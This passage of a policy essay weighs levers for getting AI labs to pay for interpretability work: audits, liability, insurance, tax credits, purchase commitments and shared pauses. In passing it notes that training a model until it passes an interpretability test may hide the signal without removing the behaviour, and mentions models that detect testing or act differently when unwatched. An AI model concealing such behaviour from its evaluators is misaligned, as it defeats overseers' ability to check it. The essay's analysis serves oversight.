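None of these audits stops a release by itself. Under the EU code, signatories will proceed only if they determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. But each lab writes its own criteria and makes the decision, with outside evaluators supplying evidence. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is enough time to train a one-layer dictionary on 512 H100s (a little over a week) and spend some time studying it.

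In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The proposal specifies the risks to test for but not the methods, so interpretability would have to compete with behavioural tests.

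Making a release depend on an interpretability test could also make the test less informative. A lab whose model fails has a strong incentive to keep training it until it passes, and that training might hide the signal the test looks for without removing the behaviour. In 2025, Amodei compared interpretability to a hidden exam that stops being informative if labs train on it or use it too often to guide training. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting evaluators keep their probes secret and by treating a bad result as grounds for an investigation instead of an automatic failure.

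### Buyers, courts and insurers

The law already requires some customers to explain their decisions. US lenders must be able to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit. Amodei mentions mortgage decisions as a case where opacity is a legal barrier to using AI. He said in 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations.

Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt under US law from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A developer that meets the conditions avoids a slow and expensive approval process, which is probably worth more than a small price premium.

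Neither rule creates much demand for dictionaries. A lender can comply by using a simple scoring formula, and a medical developer can comply by showing the guidelines and patient data behind its advice. Both rules concern the reasons for a single decision, while a safety team wants to know what else a model might do. A concept-based model like Steerling-8B would suit the rules better, but only if regulators required the model's actual reasons instead of accepting a plausible written explanation.

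A government buyer could ask for more. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each. If a contract of that size included a 5% premium for interpretability, the $10 million would pay for at least 30 single-layer dictionaries, or nearly a third of the set for every layer. It would cover only a small fraction of the roughly $500 million that an interpretable design requiring eight times the compute would add to the reference model's training. The buyer could also demand access to activations and the right to bring its own evaluators, which might be worth more than the dictionaries.

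An agency that needs the most capable model may have little power to demand extras, and a lab can decline the contract. Several agencies using the same contract terms would have more leverage. Asking a lab for probes and access alongside its standard model is also much easier than asking it to build a different model.

Courts and insurers can influence labs through the cost of accidents. In the earlier example, the lab declined a $32 million audit when it would bear $2 billion of the $10 billion in damage. It would have accepted the audit if it had to bear at least $3.2 billion. Courts could increase a lab's liability without a special statute if they came to treat a failure to use standard interpretability tests as negligence, but no such standard exists yet.

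Liability can also discourage a lab from looking inside its models. If its researchers find a feature linked to deception and the company releases the model anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer will want to show that finding to a jury. A lab that never looked has no such record. This is a serious objection to relying on liability alone, but a duty to test would answer it, because a lab could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

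Insurance could turn a lab's risk of a distant lawsuit into an annual premium. If an insurer covered $1 billion of damage and believed that an audit reduced the risk by one percentage point, it could cut the yearly premium by about $10 million. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began combining insurance with inspections in the 19th century. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, so an insurer would have to guess what an interpretability audit was worth. Insurers could more realistically start with smaller, frequent losses, such as leaks of personal data.

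### Tax credits, prizes and purchase commitments

A government can also pay for part of the work without giving grants. It can refund some of a lab's spending through a tax credit, pay a prize to the first team that succeeds, or promise in advance to buy every result that meets a standard. These options divide the risk of failure differently.

Suppose five labs could each train a set of dictionaries for every layer of their own model, at the reference model's cost of $32 million. Each set has a 50% chance of passing an agreed test, and is worth $40 million to the lab if it passes and nothing if it fails. The average benefit is $20 million, so each lab needs another $12 million on average to break even.

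| Method | Payment | Range of public cost | A lab's loss if its set fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit of 37.5% | $12 million to each lab | $60 million | $20 million |
| Purchase commitment | $24 million for each set that passes | $0 to $120 million | $32 million |
| Single prize | $62 million to one winner | $0 or $62 million | $32 million |

The average public cost is $60 million in every row. The prize has to be so large because each of the five labs has a 19% chance of winning, since a lab can pass the test and still lose to a rival. The tax credit protects labs best, but the public pays even if all five sets are useless. With a purchase commitment, the public pays only for success, and a lab that succeeds is paid even if a rival does too. A purchase commitment therefore suits audits better, since each lab has to examine its own model, while a prize is better for a new method that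 everyone can copy.

The US already gives a general tax credit for research, which can cover interpretability. It can also cover research that makes models more capable, so it doesn't make interpretability cheaper by comparison. Only a higher rate for interpretability would do that, and labs would then have a reason to relabel other work as interpretability.

Purchase commitments have worked for vaccines. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that poor countries could afford. Clinical trials could show whether a vaccine worked, but interpretability has no equally trusted test. The best substitute might be a contest like Schmidt Sciences' that pays suppliers who find the hidden behaviour. On the evidence so far, though, a probe or a search of the training data might win, so the government would get a useful detector but not necessarily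 a dictionary.

### Burdens that all rivals share

If interpretability work delays all the closed labs equally, none falls behind the others, but their shared lead over everyone else shrinks. The 16.8-million-feature dictionaries for every layer would shorten that lead by two to five months. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so the closed labs could accept the delay and stay ahead, though possibly by only a month or two.

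State laws already spread some costs this way. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorses three nearly identical laws as the basis for a de facto national standard. A company is more likely to accept a duty that also binds its competitors.

Amodei proposed using US export controls on chips to enlarge the lead. He argued that democracies could stay one or two years ahead of China this way, and could use part of that time to make interpretability reliable before building much more powerful AI. He expected that without such a lead, competition between countries would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

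By the delay formula, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a one-year lead would be enough for a design that takes eight times the compute, and a two-year lead would just reach the lower end of the estimate for weight-sparse models. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, even two years isn't enough for either. The controls would also have to produce a lead that long, and the six-to-seven-month lead in cybersecurity is well short of it. In June 2026, Amodei credited the controls with a major part of the US lead but called for tighter ones.

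In the 2025 essay, Amodei doubted that companies would slow down together, even within democratic countries, because AI was so valuable. He thought compelling evidence of danger might make a joint slowdown "just barely possible", and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

Attitudes toward slowing down have changed since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development two months later, all within nine hours of one another. These endorsements are still not an agreement, and *AI rivals found rare agreement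 on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

Amodei has since made a more specific proposal. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, describes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to develop the next one. Independent auditors and evaluators working inside the labs would check the model.

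A pause like this could considerably change the economics of interpretability, because the work would add little or no delay while every rival was waiting too. Training the dictionaries for all 120 layers takes about 11 million H100-hours, or roughly 46 days on 10,000 chips, so a lab could finish within the pause and have two to six weeks left to study the results. It would still have to pay for the chips. Labelling every feature would cost another $47 million, so it would probably label only the ones that seemed important.

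For this to work, each lab has to trust that the others are pausing. Using a model for internal research is much harder to observe than releasing one, which is presumably why the proposal puts evaluators inside the companies.

### The case against mandates

The best argument against requiring interpretability is that the tools can't certify that a model is safe. Their dictionaries of features are incomplete, and researchers can't reliably distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones using standard benchmarks. A law that accepted a clean result as proof of safety could make a dangerous model look trustworthy. This is a good argument against making models pass an interpretability test, but a weaker one against asking labs for interpretability evidence. It is useful to learn that a model detects when it is being tested, even if a negative result proves little.

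A requirement can also remain in force after it stops being useful. Amodei writes that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, the ones that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the lists missed some of the biggest risks. A legislature can't change a law as easily as a company can change its own policy. If a state had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, labs might still be training them for regulators after Google DeepMind and Anthropic had moved their main efforts elsewhere. A law should therefore specify the question, such as whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, and leave the method to evaluators.

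Fixed costs favour big companies. A set of dictionaries for every layer would take a tiny share of OpenAI's compute budget but could take nearly a quarter of MiniMax's. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The suspicion is reasonable, since large labs would gain from rules that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws protects most small developers, and the EU code lets smaller companies provide less detail. A duty set as a percentage of training compute would also be fairer than one set as a fixed number of features.

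Developers might also move. Relocating an office wouldn't help much, because New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. To avoid the law, a lab would have to give up its customers there, which would usually cost far more than an audit. A threat to leave is more credible when the mandate is expensive, or when a foreign developer publishes open weights and doesn't depend on local customers. The risk of relocation is therefore a strong objection to requiring a costly architecture, but a weak one to requiring disclosure.

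### How much each lever could move

The table ranks the measures by the most expensive work each could plausibly lead a lab to do on the reference model. The ranking is a judgement based on the costs above, and most of the highest-ranked measures are still proposals.

| Lever | Status in December 2026 | Most expensive work it could plausibly move |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pause, backed by export controls | Pause proposed; chip controls in force | Dictionaries for every layer ($32 million); an eightfold design only with a lead of about a year or more |
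| Purchase commitments and targeted tax credits | Proposed | Dictionaries for every layer |
| Liability and insurance | General law only; no agreed test | Dictionaries for every layer, if the lab bore at least $3.2 billion of the damage |
| Government purchasing | Possible through ordinary contracts | Dictionaries for several layers (about $10 million) |
| Audits | Required in Illinois from 2028 | One labelled dictionary and some circuit traces (under $900,000) |
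| Disclosure | In force in California; New York from January 2027 | A hundred probes ($250,000) |

Small changes to existing rules could make some of the cheaper interpretability work possible. The EU could give qualified evaluators a firm right to access a model's activations, where its rules now provide for access only "as appropriate". Illinois could ask auditors to report whether a lab has tested its models' internals. Neither change would cost a large lab more than about $1 million a year.

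No lever in the table could plausibly lead a lab to pay for a billion features at every layer or for a weight-sparse model. Even a subsidy covering the full cost of training the weight-sparse model wouldn't be enough, because the lab would still have to pay extra to serve it.
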